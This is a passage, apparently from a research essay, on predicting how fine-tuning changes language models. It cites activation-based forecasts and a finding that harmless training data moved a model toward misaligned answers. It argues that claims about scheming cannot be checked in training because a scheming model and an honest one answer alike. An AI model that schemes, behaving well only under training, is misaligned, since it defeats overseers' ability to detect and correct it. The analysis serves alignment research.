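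Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answers would be afterwards. These predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation. Nadaf used the first step of training to predict how much different prompts would move over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. Most of that correlation reflects which prompts are easy to move, since training on the harmless teaching material also moved the model towards misaligned answers on average.

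These forecasts use measurements of a particular network rather than an explicit prior over functions, and anyone can check them by finishing the training and asking the network the questions. A forecast about scheming can't be checked that way, because a schemer and an honest model give the same answers in training. Any amount of good behaviour in training would be consistent with both Belrose and Pope's 0.1% and Carlsmith's "substantive weight".
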